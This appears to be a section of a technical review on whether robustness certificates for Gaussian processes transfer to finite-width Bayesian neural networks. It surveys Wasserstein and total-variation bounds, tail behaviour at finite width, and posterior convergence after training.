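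One can also leave the GP's threshold unchanged, but this adds a large term to the bound unless $W$ is very small. According to *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011), a bound on the $W_1$ distance between two random variables also bounds the difference between their cumulative probabilities at every threshold, provided one of them has a density that never exceeds some constant $C$. For the largest drop in $T$, this gives $\phi_{\text{net}}(\delta) \le \phi_{\text{GP}}(\delta) + 2\sqrt{CW}$. A Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 has a peak density of about 4. With $C = 4$ and $W = 0.02$, the added term is 0.57, and reducing it to 0.04 would require $W = 0.0001$. One would also have to prove that the density of the GP's largest drop never exceeds $C$.

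A lower limit on $W$ is much easier to find than an upper one. Wiederhold and colleagues note that $W$ is at least as large as the $W_2$ distance between the two outputs at any single input. For the one-weight tanh network and its linearisation, that distance was about 0.23 at $x = 2$. With $\delta = 0.5$, the second term would be at least 0.84 for every region that contains this input.

### Comparing drops instead of values

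A certificate concerns the drop from $x^*$ to $x'$, not the values themselves. If the network were equal to the GP plus a random constant, $W$ could be large although every drop was identical. It is therefore better to compare the functions $f(x^*) - f(x)$ and $g(x^*) - g(x)$ directly. Let $D$ be the same kind of distance between these two drop functions. The argument above then gives

$$\phi_{\text{net}}(\delta) \le \phi_{\text{GP}}(\delta - \eta) + \Big(\frac{D}{\eta}\Big)^2.$$

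$D$ is never more than $2W$, so this version is never weaker.

For the two-weight network, we can calculate how much the difference can matter. With both weights near 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the network computes $f(x) = x\,(1 + 0.1(a+b) + 0.01\,ab)$, and its linearisation $g$ omits the term $0.01\,ab$. Any coupling gives an upper bound on the distance, so we use the same $a$ and $b$ for both functions. For $x^* = 1$ and $T = [0.9, 1.1]$, the values differ by at most $0.011\,|ab|$, which gives $W \le 0.011$. The drops differ by at most $0.001\,|ab|$, which gives $D \le 0.001$.

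Suppose we want to rule out drops of more than 0.15. With $\eta = 0.01$, the GP has to stay within 0.14, which it fails to do with probability 0.0023. The second term is $(0.001/0.01)^2 = 0.01$, so the network fails with probability at most 0.012. Its true failure probability is about 0.0007, so the transferred certificate is valid, but its bound is about 18 times too high. Using values instead of drops, with the same GP threshold of 0.14, would make the second term 4.84. Unlike an image classifier, this toy network has one input dimension and an error term that we can write down.

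### Certificates for the averaged prediction

The transfer is easier for the many systems that report an average over the posterior instead of a single random function. At every input in $T$, the means of $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $W$. If the GP's posterior mean falls by at most $M$ over $T$, the network's mean therefore falls by at most $M + 2W$. This bound doesn't require choosing $\eta$ or adding a probability. For the GP with one training point, the mean fell by at most 0.058, so the mean of a network at distance $W = 0.02$ would fall by at most 0.098.

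Classification can tolerate an even larger $W$. In the earlier two-class example, the GP's averaged class probability stayed above 0.71 throughout $T$. The function $\Phi$, which turned scores into probabilities, has a slope of at most 0.4. If the network's scores pass through the same function, its averaged probability stays above $0.71 - 0.4W$, so the predicted class cannot change as long as $W$ is below about 0.5. A $W$ of that size would give no information about single draws at $\delta = 0.5$.

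This argument covers the exact average under the network's weight distribution. A system that averages finitely many draws also needs a separate bound on the sampling error over $T$.

### Why weak convergence gives no value for $W$

In *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) state a convergence theorem for whole functions, which covers the continuous regions that the theorem of Matthews and colleagues does not. As the hidden layers widen at fixed depth, an untrained network with Gaussian weights converges weakly to its GP as a random continuous function. This theorem applies to ReLU and nearly every other nonlinearity in common use.

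This makes the failure probabilities agree in the limit. The largest drop over $T$ changes only slightly when the function changes slightly everywhere in $T$, so $\phi_{\text{net}}(\delta)$ approaches $\phi_{\text{GP}}(\delta)$ at every $\delta$ where $\phi_{\text{GP}}$ has no jump. But this theorem too guarantees only that some width is enough, and doesn't establish whether the width of a user's network is. Right after stating the theorem, Favaro and colleagues ask how close a random network of finite width is to the GP.

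Suppose one family of networks has $W = 1/\sqrt N$ at every width $N$, while another has $W = 1$ up to a width of one million and $1/\sqrt N$ from there on. Both converge to the same GP, so the theorem holds for both. With 500 units per layer, however, $W$ is about 0.045 in the first family and 1 in the second. A proof that uses only convergence cannot establish which value holds at that width.

Weak convergence has an exact meaning in terms of couplings. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, describe the Prokhorov metric, which is the smallest $\epsilon$ such that some coupling has a gap above $\epsilon$ with probability at most $\epsilon$. For random continuous functions on $T$, this metric goes to zero exactly when weak convergence holds. Anyone who knew its value could transfer a certificate with it:

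$$\phi_{\text{net}}(\delta) \le \phi_{\text{GP}}(\delta - 2\epsilon) + \epsilon.$$

Gibbs and Su warn that the metric is not easy to compute, but they prove that its square is at most the $W_1$ distance, using a coupling and then Markov's inequality, as above. An upper bound on a Wasserstein distance is therefore one practical way to get $\epsilon$.

The reverse does not hold, because weak convergence does not even force $W$ to shrink. Gibbs and Su repeat an example of Dudley's, in which a random variable equals $n$ with probability $1/n$ and is otherwise zero. As $n$ grows, the variable converges weakly to zero because nonzero values become rare, but its $W_1$ distance from zero stays at 1 and its $W_2$ distance is $\sqrt n$. A network that rarely produces a very large output could behave similarly. A proof that $W$ is small must therefore limit the size of rare outputs as well as their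 frequency.

### Why agreement on a grid is not enough

The network and the GP can have completely different failure probabilities even if someone has checked, or proved, that they agree almost perfectly at many inputs in $T$.

As a constructed example, let $g$ be a GP on $T = [0,1]$ that, with probability 0.99, stays within 0.5 of $g(x^*)$ everywhere. Define $f_n$ by adding to each draw of $g$ a triangular downward spike of height 1 and width $1/n$, centred at a uniformly random point in $[0,1]$. The spike covers any fixed input with probability at most $1/n$, so it covers at least one of $k$ fixed inputs with probability at most $k/n$. For fixed $k$ this goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the joint distribution of $f_n$ at those inputs converges to that of $g$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and ten test inputs, $f_n$ and $g$ agree at all ten inputs in at least 99% of draws.

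Yet every draw of $f_n$ has a spike of height 1 somewhere. Unless the spike covers $x^*$, the function falls by $1 + g(x^*) - g(x')$ from $x^*$ to the tip of the spike at $x'$. This drop exceeds 0.5 whenever $g$ stays within 0.5 of $g(x^*)$. For $n = 1{,}000$, $f_n$ therefore fails at $\delta = 0.5$ in at least 98.9% of draws, compared with at most 1% for the GP. As $n$ increases, the agreement at fixed inputs improves, but failure becomes slightly more likely.

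Averaging the gap over $T$ would also miss the spike, since for $n = 1{,}000$ the root-mean-square difference between $f_n$ and $g$ over the interval is only 0.018. $W$ therefore has to use the largest gap. The spike lowers the posterior mean at each input by at most 0.001, so a system that reports the posterior mean would be safe, but a system that uses one random draw would almost always be vulnerable.

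A ReLU network can produce the spike in $f_n$ with three hidden units, but it needs slopes of about 2,000, which a typical prior makes very unlikely. Still, a proof at finitely many inputs can't rule out such a spike unless it also limits how steep the functions can be. For example, every point in $[0,1]$ is within 0.005 of one of 101 equally spaced inputs. If neither function has a slope above 10 in absolute value, the difference between the functions anywhere in $[0,1]$ exceeds their largest difference on the grid by at most $0.005 \times 20 = 0.1$.

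Two difficulties remain. Gaussian weights are unbounded, so a randomly drawn network can be steeper than any given slope, and the proof has to bound the probability of such draws. For images, a fine enough grid still has far too many points.

### Four conditions on a usable bound

Turning a GP certificate into a certificate for a particular BNN requires a bound on $W$ (or $D$) that has an explicit constant and holds for the right posterior, at the network's actual width and over all of $T$.

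The constant matters because many theorems bound the error only by $C/\sqrt N$, for some unspecified $C$ that does not depend on the width $N$. To guarantee an error of $W = 0.02$ from such a bound, a network needs 25 units if $C = 0.1$, 2,500 if $C = 1$ and 250,000 if $C = 10$. Without a value for $C$, the theorem shows how the error shrinks but not how large it is. Favaro and colleagues note that for finitely many inputs, one could in principle work out how their constants depend on the weight variances. For whole functions, the constants depend on properties of integral operators that cannot be expressed directly in terms of the network's parameters, and Favaro and colleagues leave the problem open.

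Even with an explicit constant, the bound is useful only if it is small at the network's actual width. For a layer of 500 units, $C/\sqrt N$ is below 0.02 only if $C$ is below about 0.45. Widening the network would shrink the bound, but it would also produce a different network, which would have to be trained and tested again.

The bound must hold for the posterior that the system samples from, usually an approximate posterior $q$. Most convergence theorems concern the prior, and even a theorem that bounds the distance from the GP to the exact posterior would leave a second distance to bound, from the exact posterior to $q$. If each bound is 0.015, the triangle inequality guarantees only $W \le 0.03$ between the GP and the network under $q$. Bounding that distance directly avoids adding the two errors. A direct bound can be useful even if $q$ approximates the exact posterior poorly, because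 the certificate concerns the system in use.

Finally, the bound has to cover the whole region $T$ of the certificate, including the test point. Bounds for finite sets of inputs tend to weaken as the set grows. Wiederhold and colleagues start from a bound that, under a condition on the kernel, grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

Two results from 2026 show how hard it is to meet all these conditions together. Wiederhold and colleagues prove a bound over all of $T$ with an explicit constant at every width, but only for untrained networks with one hidden layer and polynomial units, which rules out ReLU. Adams and colleagues use mixtures of Gaussian processes to cover trained networks of finite width, but only at a finite set of inputs. They still give a computable error for a trained BNN, so the 2019 statement that the error cannot be computed is no longer true in general.

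Estimating $W$ from samples of both models does not replace a proof. Adams and colleagues point out that guarantees for sample-based approximations hold only with high probability. These guarantees also rely on assumptions, such as bounded outputs or few dimensions, that the outputs of random networks typically do not satisfy. A computer evaluates each sampled function at only finitely many inputs, so the estimate can miss a narrow spike.

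### Deploying the surrogate, or using it to search

One option is to deploy the GP instead of the network. The certificate then covers the model that makes the predictions, so $W$ is zero and nothing needs to be transferred. This is a good option when the GP predicts well enough, as the GPs of Lee and colleagues did on handwritten digits and the linearised networks of Immer and colleagues did on photographs.

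The drawbacks depend on which GP one deploys. The infinite-width GP does not learn features, and the computation for exact inference grows with the cube of the number of training points. Cardelli and colleagues used at most 2,000 digits, and using 50,000, as Lee and colleagues did, would multiply that computation by about 16,000. Cardelli and colleagues suggest sparse approximations, which replace the full training set with a smaller summary. Someone who deploys a sparse GP has to certify that GP, not the exact one it approximates.

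The linearised network keeps the features learned in training, but its certificate is harder to compute. The kernel of the linearised network, $J(x)\,S\,J(x')^\top$, generally lacks the simple form that the method of Cardelli and colleagues needs, and the mean is the trained network itself. Certifying this GP therefore requires bounds on the network's output and its derivatives with respect to the weights over all of $T$. Computing those bounds means verifying an ordinary neural network, which the surrogate was supposed to avoid.

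Deploying the GP also doesn't help people who already depend on a BNN and cannot replace it. They can still use the GP to look for weaknesses, without treating it as proof of safety. Suppose the GP's mean falls sharply at some perturbed image $x'$. A tester can draw 1,000 networks from $q$ and compare their outputs at $x^*$ and $x'$. If the output falls by more than $\delta$ in 120 of them, the BNN's failure probability over $T$ is about 12% or more, since other images in $T$ can only add failures. This estimate has ordinary sampling error, but it comes from the network itself and does not depend on $W$. If the surrogate is poor, the tester would waste some time on false alarms.

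In Cardelli and colleagues' experiments, perturbations could raise the GP's variance most in the patches that were less robust according to the GP certificate. A tester with limited time might start with those patches, although Cardelli and colleagues did not check whether real networks are weak in the same places. If none of the 1,000 networks fails at $x'$, that image is probably harmless, but the tester still doesn't know whether the rest of $T$ is.

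## How close is a finite untrained network to its Gaussian process limit?

An untrained network is the easiest place to look for a bound on $W$, because we know the exact distribution of its weights. With a single hidden layer, we can calculate part of the error by hand.

### The same covariance, but heavier tails

Take a network with $N$ ReLU units in one hidden layer, zero-mean Gaussian weights and no output bias. As in the second derivation by Lee and colleagues, the output at an input $x$ is Gaussian if we freeze the hidden layer. With hidden values $h_j(x)$ and output weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, its variance is

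$$V = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N h_j(x)^2.$$

The average of $V$ over random draws of the hidden layer is $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[h_j(x)^2]$, which is the variance of the limiting GP. The same calculation shows that the covariance between the outputs at two inputs also matches. The network and its limit therefore have the same mean and kernel at every width, so comparing only these would show no error, even with a single hidden unit.

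The difference appears in the fourth power of the output. A Gaussian with variance $V$ has an average fourth power of $3V^2$, so the network's is $3\,\mathbb{E}[V^2]$, which depends on how much $V$ varies. Let $q$ be the variance of a hidden unit's value before the ReLU. The ReLU sets half of these values to zero, so $\mathbb{E}[h_j^2] = q/2$ and $\mathbb{E}[h_j^4] = 3q^2/2$. The variance of $h_j^2$ is then $3q^2/2 - q^2/4 = 5q^2/4$, or five times its squared mean. Averaging over $N$ independent units divides this by $N$, which gives

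$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f^4]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2} = 3\Big(1+\frac5N\Big) = 3 + \frac{15}{N}.$$

Statisticians call the amount above the Gaussian's 3 the excess kurtosis. It is 0.23 for 64 units and 0.03 for 512.

A certificate concerns the drop between two inputs, and for small perturbations the drop has the same excess. Few units switch on or off between two nearby inputs. A unit that is on contributes a Gaussian amount to the drop and a unit that is off contributes nothing, just as with the output itself. Up to scale, the drop and the output therefore have nearly the same distribution, and these are its approximate tail probabilities:

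| | Beyond 3 standard deviations | Beyond 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.27% | 0.6 in a million |
| Network with 512 units | 0.29% | 1.1 in a million |
| Network with 64 units | 0.42% | 9 in a million |

An excess of 0.23 raises the probability of exceeding the limit by only about half at three standard deviations. But at five standard deviations, the 64-unit network exceeds the limit about 16 times as often as the GP. Certificates concern rare, large changes, so they depend on the tails of the distribution, where the Gaussian approximation is worst.

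Depth makes this worse. In a ReLU network with no biases and $L$ hidden layers of $N$ units, each layer multiplies the variance by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/N$. The ratio at a single input is therefore exactly $3(1+5/N)^L$. With ten layers, the ratio exceeds 3 by 0.31 for 512 units per layer and by 3.4 for 64. This fits the experiments of Matthews and colleagues, in which, among networks of equal width, deeper ones were further from their GPs.

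### Turning the frozen layer into a bound

The kurtosis measures one feature of the error. Basteri and Trevisan (2024) bound the whole distance in *Quantitative Gaussian approximation of randomly initialized deep neural networks*, also starting by freezing the layers below the output. Wiederhold and colleagues restate this bound for one hidden layer with a constant that we can evaluate.

Let $F$ be the vector of the network's outputs at $k$ chosen inputs, and let $G$ be the GP's values there. $G$ is Gaussian with covariance matrix $K$. For a frozen hidden layer, $F$ is Gaussian too, but its covariance matrix $\hat K$ depends on which hidden layer we drew. All of the error comes from the fluctuation of $\hat K$ around $K$, and the proof bounds it as follows:

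1. The squared $W_2$ distance between $F$ and $G$ is at most the average, over hidden layers, of the squared distance between a Gaussian with covariance $\hat K$ and one with covariance $K$.
2. We can draw those two Gaussians together by applying the matrix square roots $\sqrt{\hat K}$ and $\sqrt K$ to the same standard Gaussian vector. Their distance is then at most $\|\sqrt{\hat K} - \sqrt K\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the root of the sum of squared entries.
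3. This is at most $\|\hat K - K\|/\sqrt\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of $K$.
4. $\hat K$ is an average of $N$ independent matrices, one per hidden unit, so its mean squared error is $1/N$ times that of a single unit.

Writing $h$ for the vector of one hidden unit's values at the $k$ inputs, the result is

$$W_2(F, G) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\sigma_w^2\, h h^\top - K\|^2}{\lambda}}.$$

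For ReLU units, one input and an output variance of 1, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{5/N}$, with the same 5 as in the kurtosis. This is 0.28 for 64 units and 0.10 for 512. In the earlier example with $\delta = 0.5$, certifying a failure probability of 1% required $W$ below 0.025, which the bound reaches at 8,000 units. Certifying a probability of one in a million required $W$ below 0.00025, which would take 80 million units.

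Those numbers cover just one input, and a drop involves two. For a network without biases and two inputs of equal length at an angle of 0.1 radians (just under six degrees), the GP's values have correlation 0.995, so $\lambda$ is only 0.0049 and the constant rises from 2.2 to 64. With 512 units, the bound is 2.8, which is useless because drawing the network and the GP independently already gives a distance of at most 2. Moving the inputs closer together makes the bound even larger, although the network and the GP then have less room to differ in how they change from one input to the other.

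For a single pair of inputs, we can avoid the problem by applying the argument to the drop itself, which is one number and has no small eigenvalue. In this example, the drop has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the bound for 512 units is about 0.01, a tenth of the standard deviation. With many perturbed inputs, the drops form a vector, and its covariance matrix again has small eigenvalues.

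Basteri and Trevisan's theorem also covers deeper networks, with one error term of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ for each hidden layer. It requires Lipschitz units, such as ReLU and tanh, whose slope never exceeds some fixed value. *Normal approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (2023) obtains the same rate for some units that are not Lipschitz. It uses Stein's method, which measures how far a random variable is from satisfying an identity that only Gaussian variables satisfy.

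### Cancellation and the faster rate

For one input and one hidden layer of $N$ ReLU units, the true $W_2$ distance is about $1.5/N$ when $N$ is large. At 512 units this is 0.003, about 33 times smaller than the bound of 0.10.

The difference comes from cancellation. Some hidden layers give the output a variance slightly above 1 and others slightly below. A mixture of Gaussians with variances 1.1 and 0.9 is much closer to a standard Gaussian than either of them is. Step 1 of the proof measures the distance for every hidden layer separately and then averages, so the deviations above and below 1 do not cancel in the bound.

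Favaro and colleagues prove that, at a single input, the $W_1$ distance is at most $C/N$ for networks of any fixed depth. They prove the same for the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They also prove that both distances are at least $C_0/N$, even when the comparison Gaussian has exactly the network's variance, so neither can fall faster than $1/N$.

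Trevisan (2023), in *Wide deep neural networks with Gaussian weights are very close to Gaussian processes*, proved the rate $1/N$ in Wasserstein distance for several inputs, provided the limiting covariance matrix is invertible at every layer. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, extended this to total variation and to a wider class of units. Their bound has two terms. The first accounts for the error in the average of $\hat K$ and is zero for a single hidden layer. The second is roughly the square of the typical fluctuation of $\hat K$, which is of order $1/\sqrt N$, so this term is of order $1/N$.

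The invertibility condition is mild. Celli and Peccati note that if the units are continuous and not polynomial, and the network has random biases, the inputs only need to be distinct. Without biases, no input may be a multiple of another.

Total variation makes it easy to transfer a certificate at finitely many inputs. The network's probability of failing at at least one of those inputs is at most the GP's probability plus the total variation distance, without lowering the GP's threshold. The convex distance, which considers only convex sets of output vectors, is already enough. The outputs are safe if every drop is at most $\delta$, and each of these conditions restricts the output vector to one side of a plane, so the set of safe outputs is convex.

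However, total variation adds the same amount to the failure probability at every threshold. In the ReLU example with one input, it is about $0.9/N$, or 0.0017 for 512 units. Adding 0.0017 to a failure probability of 1% makes little difference, but adding it to one in a million makes the certificate more than a thousand times weaker. The actual discrepancy in the probability beyond five standard deviations was about half a millionth. Most of the 0.0017 comes from the middle of the distribution, which matters little for a certificate.

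We could calculate 0.0017 only because the example is simple. For general networks, the theorems with rate $1/N$ prove that a constant exists without giving its value, so they give no numerical bound at 512 units or any other width. Favaro and colleagues show that their constant for the convex distance grows no faster than $k^{65/24}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs, so ten times as many inputs could make it about 500 times larger. They attribute the unusual exponent to their method of proof.

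### Weights that are not Gaussian

People also initialise networks with uniform weights or weights that take only two values. The output is then not exactly Gaussian even when the hidden layer is fixed, so the proof has to bound a second error.

Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound for independent weights with enough finite moments. The bound does not involve the eigenvalues of $K$, so it does not deteriorate when two inputs are close together. But it shrinks very slowly with width. If the weights have finite moments of every order, the rate is almost $N^{-1/6}$ with one hidden layer and almost $N^{-1/36}$ with two. Halving the bound for two hidden layers would take about $2^{36}$, or 69 billion, times as many units per layer. The slow rate probably comes from the proof, which first works with a weaker distance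 and loses accuracy at every layer when it converts back. Balasubramanian and Ross suggest that $N^{-1/2}$ is presumably the best rate one could hope for, though they are not sure it is achievable without further assumptions. They say one could in principle extract the bound's constant from the proof.

In *Wide neural networks with general weights*, Celli (2026) obtains a convergence rate of $N^{-1/2}$ at any fixed depth, with constants written out in terms of the network's hyper-parameters. For several inputs, the result requires extra conditions on the units and on the limiting covariance.

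Explicit constants also let us study what happens when depth and width grow together. Celli proves that the network still approaches its GP if the depth grows no faster than $(\log_2 N)^{1/3}$, which rises only from 2.1 to 2.7 between 512 and a million units. This restriction is much stronger than necessary in some cases. For ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and suitable variances, Celli obtains a bound of order $L/N$ at one input, consistent with the excess kurtosis of about $15L/N$ calculated above.

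The table compares these theorems for finitely many inputs. Every hidden layer has width $N$, and all the theorems hold for any fixed depth.

| Result | Units | Weights | Distance | Rate | Explicit constant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basteri and Trevisan | Lipschitz | Gaussian | $W_2$ | $N^{-1/2}$ | Yes |
| *Normal approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* | Lipschitz and some others | Gaussian | $W_1$, convex | $N^{-1/2}$ | Yes |
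| Trevisan | Lipschitz | Gaussian | Wasserstein | $N^{-1}$ if $K$ is invertible, otherwise $N^{-1/2}$ | No |
| Favaro and colleagues, one input | Nearly all in use | Gaussian | $W_1$, total variation | $N^{-1}$ | No |
| Favaro and colleagues, several inputs | Nearly all in use | Gaussian | Convex | $N^{-1/2}$ | No |
| Celli and Peccati | Nearly all in use | Gaussian | $W_2$, total variation | $N^{-1}$ if $K$ is invertible | No |
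| Balasubramanian and Ross | Lipschitz | Independent, finite moments | $W_1$ | Almost $N^{-1/6}$ for one hidden layer, $N^{-1/36}$ for two | In principle |
| Celli | Lipschitz | Independent, finite moments | Wasserstein for one input, convex for several | $N^{-1/2}$ | Yes |

These theorems all concern fully connected networks. Wiederhold and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Agazzi, Mósig García and Trevisan that extends the $N^{-1/2}$ rate to essentially all standard architectures. Its constant depends on the chosen inputs in an unspecified way, so the result doesn't give a numerical bound either.

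### Bounds over a whole region

The bounds above can grow with each added input, so refining the grid does not necessarily give a bound over all of $T$, which is required for a certificate. Mathematicians have therefore also compared the network and the GP as whole random functions.

Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm (2021), in *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes*, did this for polynomial units and inputs on a sphere. Balasubramanian, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian random field approximation via Stein's method*, extended this to Lipschitz units and any depth, also for inputs on a sphere. Favaro and colleagues cover inputs in a solid ball. The next table lists bounds on the largest gap, from a comparison by Wiederhold and colleagues, and adds how many times wider the network must be to halve each bound.

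| Result | Hidden layers | Units | Inputs | Rate | Extra width to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and colleagues | One | Polynomial | Sphere | $N^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| Eldan and colleagues | One | A single power | Sphere | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Balasubramanian, Goldstein and colleagues | Any number | Lipschitz | Sphere in $d$ dimensions | Almost $N^{-1/(8d-2)}$ for one hidden layer | About $2^{8d-2}$ times |
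| Favaro and colleagues | Any number | Smooth | Ball | $N^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | One | Polynomial | Any closed, bounded set | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |

A bound that holds only on a sphere does not cover a box of perturbed images, because a sphere has no interior. Such a bound could be useful for a system that rescales every image to length 1, as Cardelli and colleagues did for their ReLU kernel. But ReLU units fall under the third row, where the rate depends on the dimension. For images with 784 pixels, halving the bound would require a network $2^{6270}$ times as wide.

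Favaro and colleagues also prove the rate $N^{-1/8}$ for ReLU units, but their distance is based on averages over the region, which a narrow spike would barely affect. The constants in both bounds are unknown. Even if both were 1, a bound of 0.02 would require $50^8$, or about 39 trillion, units per layer.

### Lifting a bound from a grid to a region

Wiederhold and colleagues obtained the result in the last row of the table by starting from Basteri and Trevisan's bound on a grid and refining the grid until it fills the region. The difficulty is keeping the bound from growing as the number of grid points $k$ increases.

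The quantity $\mathbb{E}\,\|\sigma_w^2\, h h^\top - K\|^2$ sums the squared errors of $k^2$ matrix entries, so its square root grows at most in proportion to $k$. The smallest positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ could shrink at the same time. Wiederhold and colleagues rule this out with an effective-rank condition, which requires that

$$\lambda \ge \nu k$$

for some $\nu > 0$ that is the same for every grid. The total error over the grid is then at most $D\sqrt{k/N}$, where $D$ depends on neither $k$ nor $N$. Dividing by $\sqrt k$ gives the root-mean-square error per grid point, which is at most $D/\sqrt N$ however fine the grid is.

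A small average error could still hide a narrow spike. Polynomials of limited degree can't have arbitrarily narrow spikes, and a network with polynomial units is itself a polynomial in its inputs. For units of degree $r$ and a box with $d$ dimensions, the largest absolute value of such a polynomial is at most $(r+1)^d$ times its root mean square over the box. As the grid becomes finer, the error from looking only at grid points goes to zero, and what remains is

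$$W \le \frac{C^*}{\sqrt N}, \qquad C^* = (r+1)^d\,\sqrt2\,D.$$

This holds at every width, and also for any closed set inside the box.

The effective-rank condition is very restrictive. The eigenvalues of $K$ sum to the total of the GP's variances at the $k$ points, which grows only in proportion to $k$. If every positive eigenvalue is at least $\nu k$, their number stays bounded as $k$ grows, so a finite set of random coefficients must determine the whole function. Quadratic units with one input satisfy this because the network always computes some $a + bx + cx^2$, which three coefficients determine.

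Wiederhold and colleagues verify the condition only for polynomial units. With random biases, continuous non-polynomial units, including ReLU and tanh, give an invertible $K$ at any set of distinct inputs. All $k$ eigenvalues are then positive, and the condition fails for large $k$. The same invertibility gave the fast rate $1/N$ at finitely many inputs, so this method cannot extend bounds from a grid to a region for the networks with the best grid bounds.

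Even for polynomial units, the constant can be very large. One example is a network with quadratic units, one input between $-1$ and 1, random hidden biases and no output bias. The input weights and hidden biases have variance 1, and the output weights have variance $1/N$. The formulas in the proof give $\nu \approx 0.079$ and $C^* \approx 1{,}600$. With 512 units, the bound on $W$ is 72, although the network's output has a standard deviation of at most 3.5. Reducing the bound to 0.02 would take more than six billion units. For the same network at the single input $x = 1$, Basteri and Trevisan's bound is 0.5, so most of the 72 comes from extending the bound to the whole interval.

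This gets worse with more input dimensions because of the factor $(r+1)^d$. For quadratic units, the factor is 3 with one input dimension and about 850 billion with 25, the number of pixels in a five-by-five patch.

Wiederhold and colleagues sketch a way to extend the method to other units. They would assume a weaker condition on $\lambda$ and replace the polynomial step with a general inequality between the largest and the root-mean-square value of a function. The main term in that inequality is proportional to the root mean square raised to the power $2\gamma/(2\gamma+d)$, where $\gamma \le 1$ describes how smooth the function is and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $\gamma = 1$ and $d = 25$, the power is $2/27$. For functions of a given steepness, making the root-mean-square error a million times smaller would reduce this term by a factor of only 2.8.

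The single-input lower bound by Favaro and colleagues also applies to $W$, so $W$ cannot shrink faster than $1/N$. For polynomial units, it is still not known whether $W$ shrinks like $1/N$ or like $1/\sqrt N$.

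## Does the closeness survive training?

The bounds so far compare an untrained network with the GP prior, but a certificate applies to a trained network. The distance after training depends on how the network learns. Under exact Bayesian conditioning, a very wide network approaches the GP posterior, although the known error bounds are far too large to use. Variational inference can return a wide network to the GP *prior*, as if there were no data. Gradient descent from random starting weights leads to a GP that is generally not a Bayesian posterior.

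### Exact Bayesian conditioning

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that if a network's prior converges weakly to a GP, its exact posterior converges weakly to the GP conditioned on the same data. The proof takes only a few lines. Let $\ell(f)$ be the likelihood of the training targets when the network computes the function $f$. Bayes' rule reweights functions from the prior in proportion to $\ell(f)$, so the posterior average of any quantity $h(f)$ is

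$$\mathbb{E}[h(f)\mid D] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h(f)\,\ell(f)]}{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f)]},$$

where both averages on the right are over the prior. Weak convergence means that the average of every bounded, continuous quantity converges. If $\ell$ is bounded and continuous, then $\ell$ and $h\ell$ are two such quantities for every bounded, continuous $h$. The numerator and the denominator therefore both converge to the GP's values, and so does the ratio, provided the GP's average likelihood is positive.

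For the closeness to survive training, the likelihood must depend on the weights only through the outputs at the training inputs, and it must be the same function at every width. Gaussian noise and the usual class probabilities satisfy both conditions, though with class labels the limiting posterior is not a GP. Because outputs are unbounded, convergence of the predictive means and variances also requires the corresponding averages to converge under the prior.

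The proof also works for whole functions, because it needs only that a small change to the function causes a small change in its values at the training inputs. Combined with the theorem on random continuous functions that Favaro and colleagues state, it covers a continuous region $T$ as well as a finite set of inputs. But it doesn't bound the error at any given width.

The change in a wide network's weights is a misleading measure of how much it has learned. Suppose a linear model's output is the sum of 10,000 weights, each with prior mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, so the output has variance 1. After one observation of 1 with noise variance 1, the posterior mean of the output is 0.5, but each weight's mean has moved by only 0.00005, or half a percent of its standard deviation. Hron and colleagues prove that in deep networks, too, the posterior of any fixed set of weights approaches its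 prior as the width grows, even though the posterior over functions does not. They warn that we can infer little about finite BNNs from this result.

### Checking the limit with exact samples

Matthews and colleagues had compared finite networks with GPs using long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs, but it is hard to verify that such a run has reached the exact posterior. Hron and colleagues avoided this problem with rejection sampling. They drew all the weights from the prior and accepted each draw with probability $\ell(f)/\ell_{\max}$, where $\ell$ is the likelihood and $\ell_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. The accepted draws are exact samples from the posterior.

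They did this for a network with three hidden layers, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity and noise variance 0.01, on a small dataset with one input dimension. For each width they made two million proposals:

| Units per layer | Accepted draws | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,187 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 6,796 | 0.34% |
| 100 | 8,348 | 0.42% |
| 1,000 | 8,596 | 0.43% |

As the width increased, the network's posterior mean and covariance at 100 test points approached those of the GP, and at the largest width the plotted predictions were indistinguishable. The share accepted, which estimates the network's average likelihood divided by $\ell_{\max}$, also levelled off. The proof above relies on the convergence of this average likelihood.

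The method works only on very small problems. If each of 100 data points halved the acceptance rate, a single accepted draw would take about $10^{30}$ proposals on average.

### How conditioning magnifies a small error

In the 2023 paper that proved the rate $1/N$ for untrained networks, Trevisan also bounded the distance between the two posteriors, and he believed this bound was the first. It applies to fully connected networks with Lipschitz units, Gaussian priors, and a likelihood that is bounded and Lipschitz. For finitely many training and test inputs, the $W_1$ distance is at most $C/N$ if the limiting covariance matrices are invertible on all those inputs together, and at most $C/\sqrt N$ otherwise. $C$ does not depend on the width, but Trevisan leaves its dependence on everything else implicit.

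Celli and Peccati extended the $1/N$ rate to total variation and dropped the requirement that the likelihood be Lipschitz. Their bound also covers the network's derivatives with respect to its inputs. It contains an unspecified constant multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the prior predicts the data.

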